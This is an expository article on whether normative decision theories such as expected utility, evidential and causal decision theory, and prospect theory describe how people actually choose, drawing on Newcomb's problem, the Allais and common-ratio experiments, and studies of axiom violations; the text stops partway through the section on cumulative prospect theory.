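# Whether Normative Decision Theories Describe How People Choose

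## What it would mean for a decision theory to describe people

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, chooses among options whose results are uncertain. A normative theory is about how agents ought to choose, and a descriptive theory is about how they do choose. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists built the best-known normative theories. Economists then used one of them, expected utility theory, to predict how people gamble and insure themselves, and researchers have been testing those predictions since the 1950s. Whether the theory is true of people depends partly on the experimental results and partly on what "true of people" means.

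### Gambles and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an uncertain option as a gamble (also called a "lottery" or "prospect"), which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The oldest rule for valuing gambles comes from Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat in 1654, about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Pascal multiplied each sum of money by its probability and added up the results. By this rule, an even chance of $50 or $150 is worth $100.

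Most people would rather have $100 in cash than that gamble, and they don't seem irrational for it, as the philosopher Lara Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*. Under Pascal's rule, a person should also be indifferent between keeping their last dollar and betting it at even odds of doubling it, even if losing means going without food.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging something other than money. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

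EU(gamble) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Bernoulli took the utility of a person's total wealth to be its logarithm, so each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. Suppose the person would own nothing besides the $50 or $150 from the gamble, or the $100 for certain. The base-10 logarithms of 50 and 150 are about 1.70 and 2.18, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.70 + 0.5 × 2.18 = 1.94. The utility of the certain $100 is 2. The person should therefore take the $100, and should prefer any sure sum above about $87 to the gamble.

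Later theorists dropped the logarithm and let each person have their own utilities, for money or anything else. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an observer can work out these utilities from a person's preferences among gambles, if those preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Two ways to take "if I do this"

So far the probabilities have been fixed, but in most real decisions they depend on what the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who overlooks this. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. But studying raises his chance of passing. He needs the probability of passing *if he studies*, and decision theorists disagree about what that "if" should mean.

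In evidential decision theory, the agent weighs outcomes by how likely they are given that he performs the act, whether or not the act causes them:

V(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) · u(outcome)

In causal decision theory, the agent weighs outcomes by how likely the act is to bring them about:

U(act) = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) · u(outcome)

Σ means "add up over all the possible outcomes". P(outcome | act) is an ordinary conditional probability, roughly the share of cases with the act in which the outcome also occurs. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its value carries no information about its usual causes.

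A coin of unknown bias illustrates the difference between conditional and "do" probabilities. If the coin lands heads, that is some evidence that it favours heads, so the conditional probability of heads on the next toss is higher than the original probability, even though the first toss has no influence on the second. If someone instead places the coin on the table heads up, that gives no evidence about the next toss, so the "do" probability of heads is the same as the original.

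Richard Jeffrey gave evidential decision theory its standard form in 1965. He proposed treating options as items of news, so that the agent asks which act he would be happiest to learn he had performed. Robert Stalnaker suggested the idea behind causal decision theory in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in 1978. They used the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would happen", rather than the "do" notation, which comes from the study of causal models. Lewis later averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act. These versions of causal decision theory agree in the cases that matter here.

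For the student, both formulas recommend the same choice, since studying is both a cause and a sign of passing. Most everyday decisions are like this. An observer might watch someone make sensible choices about exams, umbrellas and seat belts for a year and learn nothing about which formula fits that person better.

### Newcomb's problem

Separating the two theories requires a case in which an act is a sign of something good but does not help cause it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

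A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and is right 99% of the time both for people who take one box and for people who take two. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that the person would take both. The person knows all of this, and nobody can change the contents now.

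| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be equal to dollars. Someone who uses the evidential formula calculates:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the evidential choice is the opaque box alone, by a very wide margin.

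The causal formula does not use the 99% figure, because taking one box does not put money in it. Let q be the person's probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Taking that box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second box adds $1,000 whatever q is, so the causal choice is to take both.

This conflict arises even if the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. With these sums, the evidential calculation favours one box whenever accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be accurate enough today by exploiting statistical patterns in who chooses what.

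Philosophers have argued about the right answer for 57 years without settling it. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up with more money. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that this doesn't make the irrational choice rational. Some of them concede that a person who saw the problem coming would do well to become disposed to take one box, because that disposition could influence the prediction. But they still hold that once the boxes have been filled, taking both is rational.

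Neal argues for taking both boxes in every version of the problem that could be staged today, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor. Such a predictor, Neal argues, would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail, and the person deciding could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. The simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, so a causal reasoner who took seriously the possibility of being the simulation would also take one box. Taking one box therefore does not show that a person reasons evidentially, because the choice also depends on what they believe about how the predictor works.

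Some more ordinary problems share the structure of Newcomb's problem. In "medical" versions, an underlying condition makes people likely both to fall ill and to engage in some pleasant behaviour that is itself harmless. An evidential reasoner may avoid the behaviour because it is a bad sign, but a causal reasoner has no reason to. Another version is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two isolated players each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the players know that they think alike, each one's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it.

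### What "people follow this theory" can mean

Suppose someone asserts that people follow one of these theories. There are at least three claims they could be making.

The most modest claim is that people's choices fit the theory, meaning that for some assignment of utilities and probabilities, they choose the options that score highest on the formula. This claim is only about behaviour.

A stronger claim is that people really have beliefs and desires of the kind the theory mentions, and that these determine what they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) treats this as a bolder version of expected utility theory than the claim that people can be "described as if" they had such states. If the stronger claim is applied to evidential decision theory, people need only beliefs about which things tend to occur together, while causal decision theory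 also requires beliefs about which things depend on which.

The strongest claim is that people's minds carry out the theory's calculation. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a 1980 report for the US Department of Defense, sets out the steps for expected utility. The person lists the possible actions, then the possible consequences of each, judges how good and how probable each consequence is, multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

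One of these claims can be true without another being true. Someone who dislikes getting wet and thinks rain is likely may take an umbrella for those reasons without multiplying probabilities by utilities. A person's choices can also fit the theory when their beliefs do not. Buchak cites Lyle Zynda's example of an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and who does not maximise expected utility relative to them. This agent has exactly the same preferences as one who obeys the rules and does maximise expected utility, so nobody could distinguish the two by their choices. For the same reason, philosophers disagree about what a utility is. Some think it is something psychologically real, such as the strength of a desire, while others think it is only a convenient way to summarise preferences.

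Models of choice differ in which of these claims their authors mean to make. An as-if model predicts choices without claiming that its calculation takes place in the mind. A process model claims to describe the mental steps that lead to the choice. (Which existing models deserve the second name is itself in dispute.)

The classic defence of an as-if model dates from 1948, when the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage used expected utility to try to explain why one person might both buy insurance and gamble. A person whose utility curve flattens, like Bernoulli's logarithm, prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, so has a reason to insure. If the curve gets steeper instead, the person prefers the gamble. Friedman and Savage proposed a curve with stretches of both kinds.

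Friedman and Savage expected readers to object. The economist Chris Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes the passage in which they ask whether it is unrealistic to suppose that people "consult a wiggly utility curve before gambling or buying insurance", know the odds, and compute the expected utility of each plan. They called the objection natural but "not strictly relevant". Their hypothesis was that in a certain class of decisions people behave *as if* they made these calculations. They thought it should be judged "solely on whether it yields sufficiently accurate predictions" about those decisions, regardless of whether people believed they made the calculations or psychologists could find any evidence that they did.

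Friedman and Savage claimed that people's choices fit the theory but declined to claim that anyone performs the calculation, which is a consistent position. Finding that people don't multiply in their heads would therefore not refute them, and successful predictions, however many, would not show that people do multiply.

Research on expert judgement is a good reason to take the second point seriously. The 1980 report reviews two decades of studies in which researchers collected a professional's judgements, such as a radiologist's sorting of ulcer X-rays into benign and malignant, and looked for the weighted sum of cues that best reproduced them. Simple weighted sums did this very well, although the professionals said they reasoned in a much more complicated way, with the meaning of one cue depending on the others. One explanation is that they could not apply their complicated strategies consistently.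 Another is that weighted sums are extremely good at imitating other procedures. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that giving every cue a weight of plus or minus one usually predicts about as well as using carefully estimated weights. Expected utility is also a weighted sum, so it could predict choices well even if people use a different procedure to make them.

The modest claim can become too easy to satisfy. If a researcher may pick utilities and probabilities after each decision to suit it, some set of numbers will fit almost anything a person does. If someone turns down a good bet, for example, the researcher can say they hated the suspense. The claim that people's choices fit the theory is worth testing only if the numbers stay the same from one choice to the next, or come from somewhere other than the choice they are meant to explain.

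### Why ideals were taken for descriptions

There were respectable reasons to expect a theory of how people should choose to predict how they do choose. People are often fairly good at getting what they want, especially when they have an incentive and can learn from experience, and competition tends to drive out firms and traders who decide badly. The theory was also convenient, since it reduced every decision to the same few ingredients. And its axioms looked like principles that people would accept on reflection. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, an early critique, Daniel Ellsberg described his opponents' hope that people would tend to obey the axioms "because that is the way they would want to behave". The distinction between the ideal and the description was also unclear from early on. Magdalena Małecka notes in *The normative decision theory in economics* (2019) that von Neumann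 and Morgenstern did not present their axioms as rules that people ought to follow, and that the normative reading came later.

Friedman and Savage made the argument from reflection in 1952. They wrote that the axioms are appealing and that a reader who considers them will find that he would not deliberately violate them, which is some reason to think that people mostly don't. Starmer objects that the argument needs another premise, that people rarely act against principles they accept. A theory of how the mind works might support this premise, but Friedman and Savage had declared such theories irrelevant. The premise could also be checked against evidence, including Savage's own choices. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. He thought it over, decided that the axiom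 was right and that he had made a mistake, and changed his answer.

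## Inferring beliefs and desires from choices

The axiom that Savage violated in Paris but decided to keep is one of a short list from which mathematicians can derive expected utility theory. The derivation, called a representation theorem, proves that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms chooses exactly as a maximiser of expected utility would. This seems to offer a way to work out people's beliefs and desires without asking about them, by checking that their preferences obey the axioms and then calculating. Whether it works depends on whether people obey the axioms, and on what follows if they do.

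### From axioms to numbers

For gambles with known odds there are four axioms, as Małecka lists them:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

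Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state the fourth axiom. Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and John Nash each proposed it independently, all by 1950.

Suppose the only prizes are nothing, $3,000 and $4,000, and we give nothing a utility of 0 and $4,000 a utility of 1. We then ask a person what chance of winning $4,000, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as $3,000 for certain. The completeness axiom ensures that the person can make all the comparisons, and transitivity ensures that their preferences don't form a cycle. Continuity ensures that some chance makes the gamble exactly as good as the $3,000. If that chance is 85%, the utility of $3,000 is 0.85.

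Independence extends this to every other gamble. Since $3,000 is as good as an 85% chance of $4,000, the person must be willing to swap one for the other inside a larger gamble. A coin toss for $3,000 is therefore as good as a 42.5% chance of $4,000. Any gamble on these prizes reduces to a single chance of winning $4,000, and the person prefers whichever gamble reduces to the larger chance. That chance is the gamble's expected utility (here 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425). The observer chose the 0 and 1 points arbitrarily, as on a temperature scale, but the person's preferences then determine all the other utilities.

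Most choices in life don't come with stated odds. In 1954 Savage proved a theorem for such cases, in which the observer infers the person's probabilities as well as their utilities. Suppose someone can win $100 if it rains tomorrow, or the same $100 if the home team wins, and prefers to bet on rain. The prize is the same, so the person must think rain more likely. To estimate the probability of rain, the observer can compare bets on rain with bets on a coin for which the person is equally happy to bet on heads or tails. If the person would rather bet on rain than on heads, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, their probability of rain is between 1/2 and 3/4. Bets on more tosses narrow the range. Savage assumed that people can make arbitrarily fine comparisons, which gives exactly one probability for each event. The observer can then work out the utilities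 much as before.

Savage replaced independence with the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that result should not affect which one the person prefers. He also had to assume that how much a person values a prize does not depend on the circumstances in which they win it. Someone who would rather win an umbrella if it rains than if it stays dry may just want an umbrella when it rains, and may not think rain is likely.

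### Choices that no utilities fit

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known test of independence in 1979. They asked people to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between the same two prizes at a quarter of the odds. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, give the percentages:

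| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $3,000 for certain: 80% chose it | 80% chance of $4,000: 20% chose it |
| Second pair | 25% chance of $3,000: 35% chose it | 20% chance of $4,000: 65% chose it |

At least 45% of the participants must have taken the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. No set of utilities fits that combination. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Preferring the certain $3,000 in the first pair means that

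u($3,000) > 0.80 × u($4,000)

Preferring the riskier gamble in the second pair means that

0.20 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000)

Multiplying both sides of the second line by four gives 0.80 × u($4,000) > u($3,000), which contradicts the first line. The contradiction holds whatever the shape of the person's utility curve, and so however much they dislike risk.

The switch violates independence because the second pair has the same overall odds as a draw in which the person has a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of getting to choose between the options in the first pair. Economists call the switch the common-ratio effect, because the experimenter has divided both chances of winning by the same number. Kahneman and Tversky explained it with prospect theory, in which people give certainty extra weight, and other psychologists have used a rule of thumb called the priority heuristic.

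The effect counts equally against causal and evidential decision theory. The odds in these gambles don't depend on what the person chooses, so each gamble has the same value under both theories, and neither theory can accommodate the switch.

Allais's gambles, which led Savage to choose inconsistently, work slightly differently. A version with small sums offers either 17 Swiss francs for certain or a gamble with a 15% chance of 23 francs, an 80% chance of 17 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options include an 80% chance of 17 francs. Removing it from both leaves a choice between a 20% chance of 17 francs and a 15% chance of 23. The sure-thing principle requires the same preference in both cases, but many people choose the certain 17 francs in the first and the chance of 23 in the second.

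In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If these preferences reflect their probabilities, the first implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, since both bets in the second pair include yellow. So no assignment of probabilities would lead an expected utility maximiser to make both choices. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, and Savage's theorem doesn't allow for that preference.

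### How much of it is noise

People often choose differently when they face the same choice again. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between the same pairs of gambles eleven times each, with other choices in between. On the pairs that tested for the common-ratio and Allais effects, students picked the same gamble all eleven times in only 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once.

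Random errors can produce a common-ratio effect among people who maximise expected utility. Dividing the chances of winning by four divides the difference in expected utility by four, so an error that seldom changes the choice in the first pair often changes it in the second. Suppose everyone prefers the safer option in both pairs, but errors, distributed along a bell curve, lead 20% to choose the riskier option in the first. Errors of the same size would leave only 58% choosing the safer option in the second pair. Kahneman and Tversky found 35%, however, and errors of this kind can move the figure towards 50% but not below it.

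In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. With Kahneman and Tversky's gambles, one would ask what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what sum at 25% odds is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Someone who obeys independence gives the same answer both times. Among 900 online participants, the researchers found no systematic difference of the kind the common-ratio effect implies.

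Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations are a poor test. They prove that, under some of the 2024 paper's assumptions about noise, almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility theory. They prefer to count a violation only when most people choose the safer option in the first pair and most choose the riskier option in the second, because symmetrical errors alone cannot produce that result. An earlier survey found evidence of the effect in 78% of 143 studies. By the stricter count, 41% show the effect and another 7% show the reverse.

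Even when the majority switches from the safer option in one pair to the riskier option in another, the choices can fit expected utility theory if people have different tastes and make different kinds of errors. Suppose 70% of people prefer the safer option in both pairs, never err in the first and choose at random in the second. Suppose the other 30% prefer the riskier option in both, err a third of the time in the first pair and never in the second. Then 80% choose the safer option in the first pair and 35% in the second, just as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. But this requires the minority to err where its preference is stronger and not where it is weaker. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated people who follow prospect theory and found that a test allowing for errors this freely would reject expected utility in 3 of 10,000 runs, while their majority test rejected it in 9,727.

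Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate preference from error. People who are nearly indifferent between two options tend to choose slowly as well as inconsistently. The researchers inferred that a student truly preferred gamble A to gamble B only if, at every cut-off time, the student had chosen A at least as often as B within that time. When this holds, any model in a very broad class that fits the data must give A the higher value, however the errors are distributed. The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases.

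The common-ratio effect persisted in all three sets of gambles that tested for it. Between 52% and 65% of students truly preferred the riskier option when neither option was certain, but only 9% to 14% did when the safer option was certain. The Allais effect was weaker, with shifts of 15 and 18 percentage points in two sets out of three and no effect in the third.

So noise inflates the common-ratio effect but does not fully explain it. The effect also depends heavily on the sums involved. Experimenters have usually chosen gambles with similar average payouts, where a small change can alter the decision. McGranaghan's group used a wider range of gambles, and only 10% of their choice experiments showed a common-ratio effect by the majority test, while another 10% showed the reverse. It is also unclear what should replace expected utility theory here. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence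 Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) maps the common-ratio and Allais patterns over many gambles and finds regularities that none of the leading alternatives fits.

### What the theorem leaves open

Some philosophers have hoped that representation theorems could explain what beliefs and desires are. On this view, your degree of belief in rain is just the number that the theorem derives from your preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this cannot work. Their first objection is that real people don't satisfy the axioms, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They cite the Allais experiments and preference reversals, in which people's preferences seem to be circular. They also give everyday examples, such as that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but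 not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer.

Meacham and Weisberg's other objection would hold even if everyone obeyed the axioms. The theorem establishes that such a person could be described as maximising expected utility, not that the person actually does so. They imagine a Sherlock Holmes whose preferences satisfy every axiom. A blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he keeps choosing to protect her. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because it takes only preferences as input.

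Another problem is that the theorem's probabilities are unique only among numbers that obey the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. The new numbers put events in the same order, so they fit the same preferences, provided the rule connecting them to choice changes as well. As with Zynda's agent in the previous section, nobody could tell from the choices which numbers were right.

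One reply, which Zynda accepts, is that the two sets of numbers describe the same state of mind on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. But the two scales agree only on how events rank from most to least likely. If degrees of belief consist only of this ranking, it makes no sense to say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. Meacham and Weisberg think such facts matter to how people behave. A person deciding which of two propositions to stake a prize on will take longer if the two seem almost equally likely than if one seems certain and the other absurd.

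One can always define a person's beliefs and desires as whatever the theorem produces, but this definition has serious drawbacks. Anyone who had beliefs and desires in this sense would automatically maximise expected utility, so advising them to do it would be pointless. And the people who switched in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment would have no beliefs or desires at all.

### Whether rough conformity is enough

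Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett would have doubted that Holmes's accident is possible. If he goes on protecting Irene Adler in everything he does, it is unclear what makes it true that he wants to harm her. Both held that to have beliefs and desires is, roughly, to behave in a way that those beliefs and desires make sense of. Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing neither what a stranger means nor what the stranger believes. The interpreter cannot work out either without assuming that the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right. Davidson thought that a creature whose behaviour fitted no such pattern would have no beliefs, rather than very irrational ones. Dennett's example was a chess computer. The practical way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win and can see which moves are good. For Dennett, anything that people can reliably predict in this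 way has beliefs and desires.

David Lewis reached a similar view in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), where he treated decision theory as a tidied-up version of what everybody already assumes about belief, desire and choice. On all three views, having an ordinary mind involves some conformity to decision theory, so experiments could not show that people lack it altogether. Meacham and Weisberg would answer that this assumes the very link between mind and behaviour that the Holmes story calls into question. They also point out that beliefs are connected to emotions such as fear and anger, as well as to choices. For example, someone can know that a cockroach is harmless and still leave the room. Davidson and Lewis could accept this, since an interpreter may consider what a person says and feels as well as what they choose.

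The violations seem too small to threaten the rough version of the claim. Someone who switches in the common-ratio experiment still prefers $4,000 to $3,000 and a good chance to a poor one. Nobody concludes from the switch that this person doesn't want money or doesn't believe the stated odds, and the experiment would prove nothing if either were true. The violations also occur mostly when the options are close in value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of a person who follows prospect theory, which departs from expected utility, across 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. The common-ratio switch appeared in 383 of them, or 10.5%, and in all of those the average payouts of the first two options were within about 20% of each other.

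Ellsberg's urn is harder to accommodate. An interpreter can sensibly say that the person believes a third of the balls are red and has little idea how many are black, but this description doesn't include the single probability for black that Savage's theorem guarantees.

Someone who chooses as prospect theory describes, rather than by maximising expected utility, also has beliefs and desires that make sense of their choices. Meacham and Weisberg argue that "people approximately maximise expected utility" is an interesting claim only if no equally simple theory approximates their choices better, and they think several do. People already knew what expected utility theory gets right, such as that we generally stake more on what we are surer of, before anyone formalised it. This seems correct. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett give good reasons to credit people with beliefs and desires that mostly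 fit their choices, but no reason to think the fit follows the expected utility formula in particular.

### Second thoughts

Savage gave up his answers to Allais's questions after thinking about them. But Ellsberg reported that several people who had felt committed to the axioms, including Savage when last tested, still wanted to keep their choices in the urn problem after thinking them over.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky asked ordinary participants questions like those of Allais and Ellsberg, then gave them written arguments for and against the choices they had made. Few changed their minds. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse got a similar result in 2024 when they presented Savage's arguments to people whose choices had violated the independence axiom.

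*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this direct approach with that of *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), in which Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people what they thought of the axioms in general. They showed 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, six axioms as simple rules about coloured circles, each standing for an unknown gamble. For each rule, participants decided whether the experimenters should apply it for them or let them choose for themselves. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which earlier researchers had used to provoke violations of the axioms. Finally, the experimenters showed them each case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Real money depended on all of these decisions.

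In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, about 85% of participants adopted each axiom, and 83% adopted independence. The experiment also included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", to check that people weren't simply agreeing with whatever they were shown. Only about 10% adopted these. But adopting an axiom didn't make people any more likely to obey it, and 75% of those who adopted independence broke it at least once.

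When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

For independence, the axiom that matters most here, the evidence is much weaker. People changed their choices to fit it in only 34% of cases, and left the conflict unresolved in 47%. In a follow-up with 500 people online, those who had broken independence changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, and those who had adopted its *opposite* changed their choices to fit that just as often. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that when people revised their choices, they favoured the real axiom over its opposite for only two of the six: transitivity,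 and the rule that an option chosen from three should also be chosen when one of the other two is removed. They confirmed the result for the second rule with 451 new participants.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence may be too complicated for people to see that they have broken it. That may be part of the explanation, but one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's findings doesn't fit it well. Online participants with above-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices to fit it (27%). Those with below-average scores were more likely to change their choices (36%) than to drop independence (17%).

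Researchers have also looked for signs of error that don't depend on people's opinions of the axioms. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people, and they gave conflicting results about the common-ratio effect. Checking whether people had misunderstood the gambles gave no reason to call the effect a mistake. Asking people how confident they were suggested that not showing the effect was the mistake. The third method used similar tasks that involved no risk and had a correct answer. People showed the same pattern in those tasks, which suggested that it was an error in the gambles as well.

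Bernheim and colleagues then examined the methods themselves. Low confidence often meant only that people weren't sure they would win, or that they liked both options about equally. Many participants hadn't realised that the riskless tasks were riskless, and among those who had, the pattern was far weaker. Checking for misunderstandings was the most reliable of the three methods, but it missed a substantial share of the errors in the riskless tasks, where the researchers knew the right answers. The common-ratio effect therefore looks more like a preference than a mistake, though even the best available test would not catch every mistake.

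## Prospect theory

Prospect theory replaces the expected utility formula with one that fits choices like the common-ratio switch. Kahneman and Tversky published it in *Prospect Theory* (1979), together with the experiments that had led them to it, and revised it in 1992. They meant it purely as a description. They wrote that choosing in this way must have "normatively unacceptable consequences", which people would often want to correct if they noticed them.

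In prospect theory, a choice has two phases. The person first edits the gambles into a simpler form, then assigns each a value and chooses the one with the highest value.

### Editing and the reference point

Kahneman and Tversky listed several ways people simplify a gamble. People round, so that a 49% chance of $101 becomes an even chance of $100. They combine separate chances of winning the same prize. They set aside any sum they are sure to get, so that a gamble on $300 or $200 becomes $200 plus a chance of another $100. And they ignore whatever the options have in common.

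Ignoring the common parts can change what a person chooses. One group considered a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would receive $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000 if they got past that stage. Over the whole game, the odds are the same as in the second pair of the common-ratio experiment, where 65% of people took the chance of $4,000. In the two-stage game, 78% chose the $3,000, apparently ignoring the first stage.

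People also treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. Kahneman and Tversky asked some participants to imagine that they had just received $1,000 and could either take another $500 or accept an even chance of another $1,000. Of these, 84% took the $500. Other participants imagined receiving $2,000 and then having to either give back $500 or accept an even chance of losing $1,000, and 69% of them gambled. (The original sums were in Israeli pounds.) Yet both groups had the same choice, between ending up $1,500 richer and an even chance of ending up $1,000 or $2,000 richer. If people valued their total wealth, as Bernoulli supposed, the two groups should have chosen alike. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to touch, where the same object can feel hot or cold depending on the temperature the hand is used to.

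Prospect theory has no rule for finding the reference point. An employee who expected a raise of $500 and got $300 might see the raise as a gain of $300 or a loss of $200. The researcher has to decide which, and deciding is much easier after seeing what the employee does.

### Values and decision weights

In the second phase, each gain or loss has a value and each probability has a decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave formulas for both. They estimated the numbers in them from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure sums. With the students' median numbers, the value of a gain or loss of x dollars is

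v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is less than 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a gain of $200 has a value of 106, which is less than twice as much. Similarly, losing a second $100 hurts less than losing the first. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to count for more than gains of the same size, and it gives a $100 loss a value of about −129.

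The decision weight for a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With the students' numbers, the weights are:

| Probability | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for gains | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Weight for losses | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

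People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Going from no chance of winning to a 5% chance adds 0.13 to the decision weight, and going from 95% to certainty adds 0.21, but going from 50% to 75% adds only 0.15. Someone can know that the chance is 5% and still choose as though it were higher, because a decision weight is not a belief about how likely an outcome is.

A 5% chance of winning $100 has a weight of 0.132, and $100 has a value of 57.5, so the gamble is worth 0.132 × 57.5, or about 7.6. A sure payment of about $10 has the same value, and that is twice the gamble's average payout of $5.

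The common-ratio switch follows from the same formulas. Certainty has a weight of 1 and an 80% chance has a weight of only 0.61, so the certain $3,000 has a higher value than the chance of $4,000. When both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, the weights are 0.29 and 0.26, which are close enough that the chance of $4,000 has the higher value.

### The cumulative version

The 1979 theory gave each probability its own weight and covered only simple gambles. Applying it to longer lists of prizes leads to absurd results. For example, a ticket might pay $91, $92 and so on up to $100, each with a 10% chance. A 10% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.19, so the ten weights add up to almost 1.9, and the ticket is valued at about $180 even though it can't pay more than $100. Kahneman and Tversky dealt with this by assuming that people throw out obviously inferior options while editing,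 which some critics considered an ad hoc fix.

Tversky and Kahneman solved the problem in 1992 by adopting an idea from the economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler. They ranked the outcomes and applied the weighting function to the chance of doing *at least* that well. The decision weight for a gain is then

weight = w(chance of this outcome or better) − w(chance of something better)

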